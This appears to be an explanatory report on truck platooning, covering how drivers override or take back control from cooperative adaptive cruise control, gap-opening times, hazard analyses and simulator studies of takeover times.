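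One aim of the experiments, according to the journal article *Driver Performance in a Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control String*, was to check that drivers would override the system when the car needed to brake harder than CACC could. But none of the groups had automation that could brake fully, so the results do not show whether drivers could do better by overriding such a system. They also do not show what would happen in a truck platoon, where vehicles take longer to stop and may be less than half as far apart.

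### Hazards a driver can foresee

A driver can help more when the danger is visible before anyone needs to brake hard. For example, a car may drift towards the gap, a truck's tyre may begin to smoke, or workers may be setting out cones that are not yet on any map. The driver can then warn the other drivers or ask for a longer gap, but has to do so early because widening the gap takes several seconds.

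Peloton Technology, an American company that developed a system for two-truck platoons, relied partly on this kind of foresight. Lockridge (2019), in *Peloton's 9 Safety Principles for Truck Platooning*, reports that the company expected drivers to recognise a likely cut-in before the system did, and trained them to dissolve the platoon when they saw one. If they did not, the system would start to separate the trucks once it detected the car. The company's expectation was not a measured result, but it is plausible because a driver can notice a car edging towards the lane line before it enters the gap.

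Motorcycles are a more specific reason to keep a driver watching. HelmUK's radar could detect cars and larger vehicles cutting in, but National Highways listed reliable motorcycle detection among the features a commercial system would still need.

How much a following driver can foresee depends on where the hazard is. Suppose the driver's eyes are 2 metres behind the front of the truck and the trailer ahead is 2.6 metres wide. On a straight road with a 15-metre gap, the trailer hides a strip about 15 metres wide, or roughly four motorway lanes, at a distance of 100 metres. With a 50-metre gap, the strip would be only 5 metres wide.

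The following driver can still see a car beside the truck ahead, and can see a smoking wheel or a loose load on that truck's trailer better than anyone else. The driver usually can't see a queue or a closed lane further ahead, and debris may appear only after the truck ahead has passed over it. At 80 km/h with a 15-metre gap, the driver then has less than 0.7 seconds before reaching the debris.

Peloton tried to restore some of the lost view by showing the following driver live video from the lead truck, and gave the two drivers a hands-free radio. The radio could help when the lead driver has time to describe a hazard, but the video helps only while the following driver is watching it. Peloton also avoided some foreseeable hazards by not allowing platoons in work zones or bad weather. For example, the system could dissolve a platoon when a driver turned on the windscreen wipers. Such rules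 take over part of the driver's job, but they cannot cover a hazard that nobody has reported and no sensor detects.

Drivers may not compensate for a blocked view on their own. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites earlier road studies in which drivers followed trucks more closely than they followed cars. Researchers attributed this to the reduced view of the traffic ahead.

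Drivers may also see a hazard and leave it to the system. Early in FHWA's first experiment, a car merged directly in front of each participant and cut the headway to about half a second. Every control driver braked, but only one of the drivers using CACC did. The system widened the gap again, so the others did not need to brake. If the system missed a hazard, the driver would first have to notice that it was not responding, and would lose some of the time gained by seeing the hazard early.

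## What happens, step by step, when a driver overrides or a platoon disengages?

A following truck's automation can release the pedals almost at once, but the truck may then need 10 to 40 seconds to drop back far enough for a person to drive it safely. People who call disengagement slow may mean either delay, or a third one.

Release is the time from when the driver gives an input, or the system triggers disengagement, until the automation no longer controls the truck. Gap opening is the time the truck takes to fall back to a safe distance for manual driving. The driver also needs time to regain awareness of the traffic, and this process can begin before release and continue well after it.

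The order of these delays matters as much as their length. If the system opens the gap before releasing the controls, the driver takes over at a gap they can manage, but may wait 20 seconds to do so. If the system releases the controls first, the driver takes over immediately, but the gap may be too short for them to manage.

### How long the gap takes to open

Suppose two trucks are travelling at 80 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the following truck needs a two-second headway, or 44.4 metres. It has to fall back 29.4 metres. If it slows to 75 km/h, it drops back 1.39 metres every second, so the gap takes about 21 seconds to open, during which the truck covers about 440 metres.

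This ignores the time spent changing speed. If the truck slows down and speeds up again at a gentle 0.5 m/s², the manoeuvre takes about 24 seconds. A speed difference of 10 km/h, ENSEMBLE's limit for a planned widening, would cut the 21 seconds to about 11. Slowing the whole platoon together is no substitute for widening the gap, because the trucks would have to slow to 27 km/h for 15 metres to be a two-second headway.

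With three trucks, the last one has to fall back 58.9 metres from the lead truck, because both gaps must open. If the gaps open together, the middle truck drives at 75 km/h and the last truck at 70 km/h. If no truck may go below 75 km/h, they have to open one after the other, which takes twice as long.

| Speed difference between neighbouring trucks | Two trucks | Three trucks, both gaps together | Three trucks, one gap at a time |
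|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 21 s | 21 s, last truck at 70 km/h | 42 s, last truck at 75 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 11 s | 11 s, last truck at 60 km/h | 21 s, last truck at 70 km/h |

The last truck also has to start slowing in time. If the middle truck drops to 75 km/h while the last one stays at 80, the 15-metre gap between them closes in 11 seconds. The trucks therefore still need automatic speed control while the platoon dissolves.

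### What instant release leaves the driver with

If the automation releases the controls at a gap of 15 metres and nobody presses the accelerator, the truck drops back only slowly. If it loses speed at 0.2 m/s², a plausible figure for a loaded truck on a level road, the gap grows by only 2.5 metres in the first five seconds. On a downhill gradient of 2% or more, the gap would not grow at all.

The driver is safe only while the lead truck holds its speed. If the lead truck slows and the driver slows equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h would use up 8.3 of the 15 metres. Slowing by 36 km/h would use up all 15, so even ordinary braking for a queue could end in a collision.

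The driver could brake as soon as they had control. Braking steadily at 1 m/s² would open the gap to 44 metres in less than 8 seconds. But the truck would then be travelling at about 52 km/h on a motorway, and any vehicle close behind would have to brake too.

### What each control does

#### The brake

Pressing the brake is the most direct override, and the gap ahead starts to grow as soon as the truck is slower than the one in front. In 2016, a journalist from the trade magazine CCJ rode in the following truck of a Navistar demonstration at the company's Indiana proving ground. The automation controlled the truck's speed and steering as it followed about 20 metres behind the lead truck. The driver could take over by pressing any pedal, and the brake pedal worked as it normally would.

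A driver who brakes as hard as possible for a hazard that nobody else has seen could be hit by the truck behind. If the middle driver in a three-truck platoon brakes, the last truck receives the braking data by radio and starts to brake almost immediately, but it may not be able to brake as hard. In the earlier example of trucks that brake at 8 and 5 m/s², the second truck needed a gap of 23 metres even with a delay of only 0.2 seconds. At 15 metres, it would hit the truck ahead.

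*Platoon Controller State Machine* (Switkes, Erlien and Laubinger, 2019), a patent application from Peloton, describes a controller that uses data from the lead truck to calculate how hard the following truck should brake. If the truck needs to brake harder than the controller can command, a voice tells the driver to "BRAKE NOW". The driver's braking then adds to the automatic braking, the combination that worked best in FHWA's simulator experiments.

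#### The accelerator

Pressing the accelerator shortens an already short gap. A truck accelerating at 0.3 m/s² would close a 15-metre gap in 10 seconds if the truck ahead kept its speed and nothing intervened.

Pressing the accelerator overrides ordinary cruise control only temporarily, but in Navistar's demonstration it returned control to the driver. In Peloton's system, the accelerator was one of two pedals the driver could use to take over after the gap had opened.

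Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone (2021) proposed a further rule in *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems*, a safety study for NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Under this rule, the platoon would disengage if a following truck accelerated faster than the lead truck, unless it was returning to its set distance. That would stop a faulty controller from driving the truck into the trailer ahead. But if the rule also applied when a driver pressed the accelerator, it would end automatic control just as the gap was closing.

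#### The steering wheel

If the following driver is already steering, turning the wheel doesn't override the automation, though it can take the truck out of its lane and away from the vehicle its radar is tracking. If the automation is steering, turning the wheel overrides that steering. If automatic speed control continues, the truck still keeps its distance and brakes when the truck ahead does. But if any steering input ends all automation, a driver who only wants to correct the truck's position in the lane also loses automatic braking.

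Polinori and colleagues listed steering override and speed override as separate functions, so a driver could take over one while the system kept controlling the other. But they proposed disengaging the platoon during lane changes, when a truck fails to hold its lane position, and when sideways acceleration passes a limit.

A truck may benefit when the one ahead of it leaves the platoon. If the middle truck changes lanes, the last truck is about 47 metres behind the lead truck, a gap of slightly more than two seconds at 80 km/h. Its automation should keep that distance until the driver has decided whether to continue.

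#### The switch

A disengagement switch can either release the controls immediately or make the system start separating the trucks. Peloton chose separation, and according to Lockridge, either driver could start it at any time. The following truck's system then widened the gap to a safe distance for manual driving, and the following driver took over with the brake or accelerator.

In Navistar's demonstration, leaving the platoon cut the radio link and returned control to the driver. ENSEMBLE's Support Function also releases the controls immediately, but its trucks follow at longer gaps.

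### What happens when the system ends the platoon

Switkes and colleagues describe a controller that continually runs a series of checks while the trucks are platooning. If any check fails, the following truck enters a "dissolve" state. They list no such state for the lead truck, presumably because only the following truck has to drop back. The following truck's options then depend on what has gone wrong.

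#### A car cuts in

When a car cuts in between the trucks, the following truck has to make room for it, whether or not the platoon continues. Peloton's system started to dissolve the platoon and alerted the drivers as soon as it detected the car. Polinori and colleagues instead described a system that brakes and then follows the car using ordinary adaptive cruise control. If the car stays too long and the lead truck gets too far ahead, the system ends the platoon and tells the other drivers.

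Waiting makes sense when a car is only crossing the lane to reach an exit, because the trucks can close up again without repeating the whole joining procedure. ENSEMBLE's design is similar. In either design, any platoon truck further back has to slow down with the one in front of it.

If a car cut in too close in front of the lead truck, Peloton's system slowed the following truck and began to separate the pair. This is the most useful automatic trigger because it starts to open the gap before the lead driver has to brake hard.

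#### The radio link fails

A truck that loses the radio link still has its radar, so its automation can open the gap without the driver's help. But while the gap is still short, the automation will detect braking by the truck ahead later than it did with the link.

The system has to decide how long to wait for the missing messages. Switkes and colleagues specify only a "designated period of time". ENSEMBLE's trucks sent data every 50 milliseconds, so a half-second wait would mean ten missing messages. A very short limit would cause unnecessary separations, and radio problems already caused about two per trip in the German A9 trial. With a longer limit, the truck would travel further at platoon distance without the early braking signal. Peloton dissolved the platoon immediately if it detected jamming.

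#### A sensor fails

If the radar fails, the following truck can still receive the lead truck's position and braking data, but it may not detect a car in the gap. If the radar and the radio data disagree, the controller may not be able to determine which is correct. Polinori and colleagues proposed disengaging in that case and recognised that the driver might get little notice.

This failure is the hardest to handle by opening the gap first, because the automation needs a reliable distance measurement to open it. A second sensor could supply that measurement for the 20 seconds or so the manoeuvre takes. Without one, the driver may have to take over while the truck is still at its platooning distance.

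#### The platoon leaves its ODD

The system can prepare for some limits because they are on a map. Polinori and colleagues assumed that their platoons could not cross bridges or go through tunnels or work zones, so the system had to end platooning before the trucks reached one. It would send the same alert to the lead and following drivers. In the 5 km/h example, two trucks would have to start separating at least 440 metres before the limit, and three trucks opening one gap at a time would need almost 900 metres.

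Rain comes with less warning, and a wet road lengthens stopping distances before the gap has opened. For bad weather, the study described a notification for the driver to end platooning within a set time. This adds the driver's response time to the time it takes to widen the gap. Peloton avoided this delay by letting wiper use or the truck's stability control trigger the separation directly.

#### The lead driver swerves

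The most abrupt handover in the US study happens when the lead driver swerves in a platoon with automated steering. The system detects the swerve from the steering wheel, the sideways acceleration and the truck's position, then disengages so that the other trucks do not copy it. The following drivers must immediately take over both steering and speed control while driving at a short gap, probably with an obstacle ahead that they cannot see.

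### How the designs compare

| Design | Who steers the following truck? | How does the driver take over? | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton | Driver | Ends the platoon, waits for the gap to open, then presses a pedal | A safe manual distance |
| Navistar demonstration | Automation | Presses any pedal or leaves the platoon | About 20 m, adjustable by the driver |
| ENSEMBLE Support Function | Driver | Switches it off at any moment | At least 31 to 36 m at 80 km/h, depending on the brand |

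California PATH's trucks used CACC to control speed while the drivers steered. The system kept a constant time headway, so the distance between trucks shrank as they slowed. At 0.6 seconds, the gap is 13 metres at 80 km/h and 10 metres at 60 km/h. According to FHWA (2017), one aim of the project was to measure energy savings at the gaps drivers chose. A driver who can choose the gap can select a longer one and let the automation open it before switching off. This gives much the same result as Peloton's dissolve procedure, if the driver has time and remembers.

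Developers have published few timings. Polinori and colleagues found about ten prototype systems from the previous decade, but too little public information on how they formed and dissolved platoons. Of the designs compared here, ENSEMBLE's has the most specific figures. At its 10 km/h limit, widening the gap from 31 metres to two seconds of travel would take about 5 seconds. Mascalchi and colleagues set only requirements for the software that controls each truck, because every brand would build its own version. Drivers might therefore still notice differences between brands.

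Peloton's order of events is better when the automation still works and nobody needs to act urgently, but Navistar's is better when the automation is the problem. If a faulty controller is accelerating the truck towards the trailer ahead, the driver cannot rely on it to open the gap. A close-following system with a driver as backup therefore needs both a planned separation and a brake pedal that works throughout it. Whether the system should ever limit the driver's braking is a separate question.

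### What the US hazard analysis found

Polinori and colleagues at Battelle, a research organisation, studied two hypothetical systems, with Volvo, SAE International and the brake maker WABCO as subcontractors. The Level 1 system was a pair of trucks in which the following driver steered, and the Level 2 system was a platoon of three in which the following trucks also steered automatically. Both systems relied on drivers paying full attention at all times.

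The team identified 57 hazards and 71 safety measures, then asked representatives of trucking companies, vehicle inspectors and engineers for comments. The team rated each hazard by how severe injuries could be, how often people would be exposed to it, and how well a driver could control it. ISO 26262 combines these ratings into a risk class from A to D, or a lower class called QM, for which normal quality management is enough. The team then repeated the ratings, assuming the safety measures were in place.

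In the study, disengagement is both a hazard and a remedy. A lost radio link is in class A because the platoon may disengage, yet one measure against it is to disengage when the link fails. Another is that the driver must be prepared to take over and brake, which the team listed as a measure against 45 of the 57 hazards.

The study also called for following distances that account for accepted reaction times. Taken literally, this would rule out a 15-metre gap at 80 km/h whenever the driver is the backup. ENSEMBLE reached the same conclusion.

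One proposed measure was to notify drivers before the system disengages. The team proposed it for hazards such as unsafe lane changes and the lead driver's swerve, but not for lost radio links, corrupted commands or conflicting sensor data, which are the failures most likely to cause a sudden disengagement. To give a warning in these cases, the system would have to keep controlling the truck for a while after the failure, which requires backup equipment as well as an alarm.

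The same problem affects drivers who fall asleep or become ill. The study proposed a button that the driver must press regularly, and said the platoon should "safely" disengage if the driver stopped responding. But it also identified the hazard that an incapacitated driver could not steer after disengagement. It would be safer to keep the automation in control until the truck reached a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Level 1 and Level 2 systems generally cannot do this by themselves.

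The team required that following drivers be able to take over speed control and any automatic steering, and that either driver be able to end the two-truck platoon at any time. They also considered a failure in which the system doesn't register the driver's command. The driver and the automation could then give conflicting commands, leading to unsafe speed or steering and a crash. The team rated this event 1 for severity, exposure and controllability. A severity of 1 means light or moderate injuries, which seems too low for a truck crash at motorway speed.

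In the team's summary, eight hazards remained above QM even with the safety measures:

- Traffic stops unexpectedly.
- There is debris on the road.
- The trucks' tyres have worn unequally.
- The lead truck loses steering control.
- A following truck loses steering control.
- Someone launches a cyberattack on a following truck's communications.
- A motorcycle cuts in.
- The lead driver swerves.

The risk classes are not reliable enough to rank these hazards. The summary puts the lead driver's swerve in class B, while the detailed assessment gives it QM. Another hazard, a following driver who takes risks to stay in the platoon, falls from class B to QM even though none of its three ratings changes. The team also described its ratings as subjective. The study is more useful as a list of situations to design for than as a measure of their danger.

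The team then traced how combinations of failures could lead to four of the hazards. The two main weak points were the collision mitigation system, which brakes when the truck gets too close to the vehicle ahead, and poor training or operation, including drivers who fail to disengage when conditions require it. Engineers can test the electronics against a limited number of failures, but the team thought testing for human error was much harder.

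Alrik Svenson, an NHTSA research engineer quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Truck Platooning an Evolving Pathway to Full Autonomy*, suggested training and procedures that consider drivers' workload and the information they receive. ENSEMBLE's *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022) uses a similar method for European platoons and adds safety goals and a concept for meeting them.

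### When all the drivers take over together

If every truck in a platoon returns to manual control at the same moment, all the following drivers want more room, and the traffic behind has to slow down to provide it. Three trucks that go from 15-metre gaps to two-second headways at 80 km/h take up 59 metres more road. Ten trucks would take up 265 metres more.

In *The Disbanding Attack*, Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues simulated a line of 20 platoons, each with ten vehicles 5 metres apart. When all the drivers in the front platoon took over, they slowed down, widened their gaps and sped up again without colliding. The disturbance grew as it passed back through the platoons behind, which were still automated. One platoon stopped for almost 30 seconds, and the whole line took about 10 minutes to recover. With 80 platoons, recovery took 43 minutes.

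These figures do not predict what would happen on a road with a few truck platoons, because the simulated vehicles were not trucks, a mathematical model represented the drivers, and there was no other traffic between the platoons. The result does show that a handover can be safe for the vehicles involved and still cause vehicles further back to stop.

Opening one gap at a time would disturb the traffic behind less. In the three-truck example, that traffic would meet a truck travelling at 75 km/h for 42 seconds instead of one at 70 km/h for 21 seconds, but one pair of trucks would have to stay close together for longer. Al-Hashimi and colleagues also designed a way for the platoons behind to coordinate their speeds, and tested it with small robots, which slowed smoothly without colliding. Both methods need working automation in the vehicles that have to wait or slow down, so the gaps can't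 be opened in turn if a fault has already returned every truck in the platoon to manual control.

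## How quickly and how well do platoon drivers take back control?

Professional truck drivers in a simulator took about 2.5 seconds on average to respond to a routine takeover request if they had been watching the road, and about 5.5 seconds if they had been holding a tablet or resting with their eyes closed. They then spent more than a minute dropping back to a distance that suited them. Drivers react faster in an emergency, but even those who expected the truck ahead to brake took about 0.6 seconds. With a 15-metre gap between trucks, hard braking may leave them only 0.3 seconds to react.

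### Why the first input does not end a takeover

A driver who receives a takeover request has to notice and understand it. They then move their hands and feet to the controls, which may involve putting something down, and brake, steer or press a button. They also have to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, which can begin before they touch the controls and continue long afterwards. *Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of Twente, cites an experiment in which people watching video clips of traffic needed up to 20 seconds to understand the scene.

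Takeover time ends at the first effective input, so it can be short even when the driver has not yet grasped the situation, and the danger can keep growing after that input. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on ordinary roads, made by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The vehicles had Level 2 driver assistance and were not in platoons. Wang and Zhou analyzed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle.

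In 65.6% of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off, typically by a small fraction of a second. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the vehicle was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance ended. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these 2,031 takeovers, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the assistance ended than in the five seconds before. About a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

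This shows that a driver's first touch of the brake may not be enough. It does not show that switching off the assistance made matters worse, because the vehicles were already getting closer. By Wang and Zhou's formula, time to collision starts to rise only when the following vehicle's deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle ahead by more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. A truck 15 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s (18 km/h) would have to slow 1.7 m/s² faster than the truck ahead. A gentle press of the pedal would count as a takeover but would not slow the truck that much.

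### How truck drivers responded to a routine request

Zhang analysed an experiment with 22 professional truck drivers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They sat in a DAF cab on a moving simulator and followed a lead truck at 80 km/h with a headway of 0.8 seconds, or about 18 metres. The automation controlled speed and steering, and the drivers did not have to supervise it.

In one drive, drivers watched the road for four minutes. In others, they spent eight minutes using a hand-held tablet or resting with their eyes closed. A text message and a sound then signaled them to take over, and they did so by pressing a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready.

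| Before the request | Noticing | Moving and pressing the button | Average total | Standard deviation | Fastest and slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.8 s | 1.7 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.8 and 3.8 s |
| Holding a tablet | 0.9 s | 4.6 s | 5.5 s | 1.4 s | 3.6 and 8.5 s |
| Eyes closed | 1.9 s | 3.5 s | 5.4 s | 2.4 s | 2.2 and 11.3 s |

The drivers with tablets noticed the request almost as quickly as those watching the road. They were slower to take back control mainly because they had to put the tablet away, and two also had to put on or take off their glasses. In the eyes-closed drives, six drivers had leaned back to rest and needed to adjust their seats. One seemed to have fallen asleep within the eight minutes, and looked confused for the first few seconds after waking.

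A second experiment, with data from 22 other truck drivers, used a tablet fixed to the centre console. Drivers using it took back control 2.8 seconds sooner on average than those who had held a tablet in the first experiment. The slowest takeover, 13.3 seconds, again came from a driver whose eyes had been closed.

A platooning system has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. In the first experiment, 95% of takeovers took less than 8.5 seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 190 metres. The automation must keep working throughout. If it also has to open the gap, which may take 20 seconds, it can request the takeover when it starts doing so, so that the driver gets ready while the truck drops back.

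### How long drivers took to settle

The simulated system handed over control without first widening the gap. In the first experiment, the trucks wandered more within their lane for about 10 seconds after the handover, and their speed became steady within 20 seconds. The drivers kept dropping back for about 90 seconds, until they reached a headway of about 2.7 seconds. They had averaged 3.2 seconds when driving manually from the start.

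In the second experiment, drivers who had been watching the road or using the tablet were still following more closely after two minutes than in their manual drives. Evidence from public roads is mixed. In Germany's A9 trial, some drivers kept following too closely after the platoon had dissolved. But Zhang cites a study by Castritius and colleagues (2020), who found no significant difference between truck drivers' headways before and after platooning. They warned that traffic conditions might explain why their result differed from the simulator findings.

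Drivers who had been watching the truck ahead took over sooner than those who had been looking at a tablet or resting, but they then kept shorter headways. Zhang suggests that their eyes had adapted to the short gap, so it no longer looked dangerous. A system could counter this by displaying the headway for a few minutes after the platoon ends.

The experimenters also tested whether drivers who pressed the button were ready to drive. In some runs of the first experiment, the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, starting three seconds after the takeover. The drivers braked after 1.07 seconds on average, and nobody crashed.

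The test was fairly mild because the lead truck slowed by only 36 km/h. A follower that braked just as hard after a 1.07-second delay lost about 11 of the 19 metres between the trucks. If the lead truck had braked to a stop, the same delay would have required about 24 metres. A driver can also press the button to take over without being ready. In the second experiment, where the lead truck braked as soon as the driver took over, one driver who had been resting with closed eyes pressed the button and then braked too late to avoid a collision.

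Widening the gap before handing back control gives drivers more room, but they may still be slow to react. Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema tested this in *Transition of Control*, using a car simulator in which 16 people followed another vehicle at 100 km/h with a headway between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. When a driver switched the system off, the system widened the gap for 10 or 15 seconds before it released the speed and steering controls.

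After taking back control, the drivers seemed slower to brake for the vehicle ahead than in an earlier manual drive, despite following at similar headways. They also turned the steering wheel further in the first three seconds. A five-second countdown before the handover made little difference. The group was too small for firm conclusions, the automated run with the braking test always came last, and the comparison left out two drivers who never braked. Willemsen and colleagues suggested making automatic emergency braking more sensitive for a short time after a handover, although this would cause more false alarms.

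### Why these are not emergency braking times

The truck drivers in the routine tests had no time limit, so their times reflect comfort as well as ability. Drivers in a car simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), which Zhang discusses, also had no time limit and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. These times don't show that a driver might need 25 seconds to brake in an emergency, or that one who takes over in two seconds could prevent a crash at 15 metres.

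In Zhang's review of 129 studies, average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 20 seconds, and urgency was one of the strongest influences on them. Drivers who hurry to take over may drive less well. In one car experiment, drivers given seven seconds' notice checked their mirrors less and made riskier evasive manoeuvres than people who had been driving manually.

Zhang also describes emergency tests from Japan's Energy ITS platooning project. Drivers followed at 80 km/h with a headway of 0.45 seconds, or 10 metres, and were told to brake as soon as the truck ahead showed its brake lights. They took about 0.6 seconds on average, and could avoid a collision only if their truck braked harder than the one in front. These drivers were alert and knew that an emergency was coming, so the result is close to the best a human driver could do.

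The 22 drivers in Zhang's first experiment also faced an unexpected failure. They were following 0.3 seconds, or less than 7 metres, behind the truck ahead and had been told to watch the traffic. They received a warning to take over, and the lead truck swerved around a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. Zhang gives the time to collision as about 6.5 seconds, although covering that distance at 80 km/h takes nine. Drivers following an ordinary trailer first braked or steered after 2.7 seconds on average, and all 22 drivers avoided a crash.

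The drivers had that long only because the lead truck moved out of the way. If it had braked in its lane at 5 m/s², a following truck that did not slow would have hit its trailer in about 1.6 seconds.

*In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) tested sudden handovers at a short gap. In a moving simulator, fifty people with ordinary driving licences drove 10 metres behind another vehicle at 80 km/h. When the lead vehicle braked, the platoon link disconnected and the driver had to respond.

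Participants crashed in 88 (30%) of the 293 trials analysed. They crashed about as often when the lead vehicle slowed at 2 m/s² as at 6 m/s², perhaps because gentle braking is harder to notice. Truck drivers might do better, but trucks take longer to stop.

### Workload, trust and attention

A driver's state before a takeover request depends partly on how much the automation does. Hager and colleagues report that a truck-platooning simulator study by Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund found that partial automation made supervising more demanding, while higher automation left drivers sleepier and less alert. Neither state prepares a driver well for a sudden takeover. Higher automation may reduce the workload, but it also makes the driver less useful as a backup.

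Hager and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers showed more physical signs of stress as the gap between trucks shrank. In one study, people became less comfortable below about 16 metres and saw more risk below about 7.

A following driver may also find it hard to keep watching a trailer that fills most of the view. When the drivers in Zhang's failure test followed an ordinary trailer, they looked through the windscreen only 62% of the time, compared with 85% when driving manually. Zhang took this as a sign of falling attention. But when the drivers looked away, they mostly looked out of the left window, where they could see the next lane, so some may have been looking for traffic that the trailer hid.

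Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) describes a trial that set out to measure such effects on the road between Calgary and Edmonton. Data collection was planned for six months but lasted only three weeks, in January 2022. The researchers needed 20 drivers to detect differences between conditions, but only nine took part, for between one and five sessions each. An instructor rode in the cab, which would have helped keep the drivers alert. The drivers also had to cope with faults in a system still in development, so their stress was not a response to platooning alone.

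The trial's planned headways of 3 to 5 seconds were longer than the two seconds recommended for manual driving. At 80 km/h, even the shortest is 67 metres, so the trial could not show how drivers cope with a takeover at 15 metres.

The shortened study, which the Alberta Motor Transport Association calls a proof of concept, mainly showed that researchers could measure drivers' eye movements and brain activity during real truck journeys. The drivers also took four tests on a tablet before and after their trips. Their results on a reaction test changed over the long working day, but the other tests mostly did not detect an effect. The questionnaires drew attention to schedules, seats and training.

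### Which remedies helped?

Earlier warnings and shared control improved driving on average, but both carried risks. Video of the road ahead changed where drivers looked and how hard they braked, without making them respond sooner. A display of the platoon's status made drivers intervene less, but it did not reduce crashes.

#### Earlier warnings

Zhang tested an early warning for drivers to watch the road in case they had to take over. The experiment used a car simulator at about 50 km/h, not a platoon, and the results cover 38 drivers. Twelve seconds before the car reached a pedestrian crossing, the driver received a "monitoring request" to pay attention. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would reach the crossing.

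With the earlier warning, drivers braked 1.86 seconds after the takeover request, compared with 2.30 seconds without it. They put their hands on the wheel three seconds sooner and kept a slightly larger safety margin. They also reported less workload and more trust, and 31 of the 38 preferred the system with both messages.

In a final test, the system gave the early warning but no takeover request, although pedestrians were crossing. Three of the 38 drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but still hit the pedestrians. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. Some drivers also prepared less after several early warnings that led to nothing.

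For a platoon, the method suits limits the system knows about in advance, such as a tunnel or mapped roadworks, but it cannot give 12 seconds' notice of a radar failure. Drivers would also need to understand that the absence of a takeover request does not mean the road is safe.

#### Sharing control

Under shared control, the automation stays partly in charge while the driver takes over. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested this with 32 drivers in a car simulator on a city street. The driver supplied half of the steering and pedal input, and a recording of an experienced driver on the same route supplied the other half. The lead vehicle braked at 9.8 m/s², either at the moment of the takeover request or one second later.

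The lowest time to collision was significantly longer with shared control in both situations. In the more urgent one, it increased by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers. But with shared control, drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they expected the automation to help, and several crashed. Worse performance was associated with a higher reported workload.

An equal split would be a poor rule for braking in a platoon. If the driver braked at 6 m/s² and the automation commanded 2 m/s², the truck would brake at only 4 m/s². A better system would apply the stronger of the two commands, or add the driver's braking to the automation's, as Peloton's design did. Zhou and colleagues did not test these alternatives, only the equal split.

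#### Video from the lead truck

In Zhang's failure test, 12 of the 22 drivers followed a trailer with a simulated screen on its back that showed the road ahead of the lead truck. These drivers looked through the windscreen 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the ten who followed an ordinary trailer. But they did not respond sooner. They took 2.9 seconds on average and the other group took 2.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

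Among drivers who braked hard enough to compare, those with the screen reached a lower peak deceleration (5.3 m/s²) than those without it (6.1 m/s²). Some may have seen the obstacle before the warning and felt less need to brake hard. Zhang also reports a significant difference in steering, but the published averages and spreads do not support it.

A screen in the cab would be cheaper and harder to damage than one on a trailer. Hager and colleagues cite an experiment in which live video from the lead truck made drivers calmer at short gaps, judging by their breathing and skin conductance. Those measurements do not show that the video would help anyone avoid a crash.

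#### A display of the gap and connection

In their own experiment, Hager and colleagues tested a simpler display that showed the distance to the lead vehicle and whether the platoon was connected, and sounded an alarm when the gap became too short. Every participant drove with and without it. Before the lead vehicle braked, participants intervened about 1.1 times per trial with the display and 1.8 times without it.

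Hager and colleagues count this as an improvement because fewer interventions disturb the platoon less. It is less clearly good for safety. Participants often intervened because they thought 10 metres was too close, so a display that reassured them may have kept them at a dangerous distance.

Drivers crashed in 56 of 145 trials with the display and 32 of 148 without it. The difference was not statistically significant after Hager and colleagues adjusted for trial order and differences between participants, but it gives no reason to think that the display prevented crashes. They also found no significant effect on response time, but they describe that analysis as covering only trials with a headway of at least two seconds, which would exclude drivers still 10 metres behind.

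#### Training

None of these experiments compared trained drivers with untrained ones, so the evidence for training is indirect. In the early-warning experiment, drivers braked 1.82 seconds after their second takeover request, compared with 2.06 seconds after their first. But the same practice may have taught some of them to wait for requests, including a later one that never came.

Driving experience may also help. Zhang compared the truck drivers with 18 car drivers who did a matching experiment. When the vehicle ahead braked after they had been using a tablet, the truck drivers responded in about 1.0 seconds and the car drivers in 1.9. Zhang thinks training and expertise may explain the difference, but the truck drivers were also travelling more slowly and knew that their vehicles took longer to stop.

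Training for platoon drivers should therefore include cases where a warning never comes or a handover goes wrong. It could also teach them to check their following distance after leaving a platoon, when a short gap may still look normal.

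## How much human intervention have automated-highway schemes allowed?

Automated-highway schemes have usually given people less to do the closer together the vehicles drove. Designers mostly gave people in following vehicles no part in the driving when gaps were under 10 metres, but kept a driver at the wheel when gaps were about 35 metres. The driverless trucks now in service do not platoon, and people intervene mainly by sending them advice remotely.

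| Scheme | Gap | What a person in a following vehicle could do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego demonstration, 1997 | 6.5 m | Switch the automation off, or take over if an actuator failed | More cars per lane |
| SARTRE, 2009 to 2012 | Up to 6 m | Read or rest, and leave the platoon on request | Less congestion and fuel use, without rebuilding roads |
| Japan's supervised trucks, 2018 | 35 m | Steer | Safer and less tiring driving |
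| Japan's driverless followers, 2021 | 5 to 9 m | Nothing, as the driving seat was empty | Fewer drivers per load |

### Why the US programme of the 1990s excluded drivers

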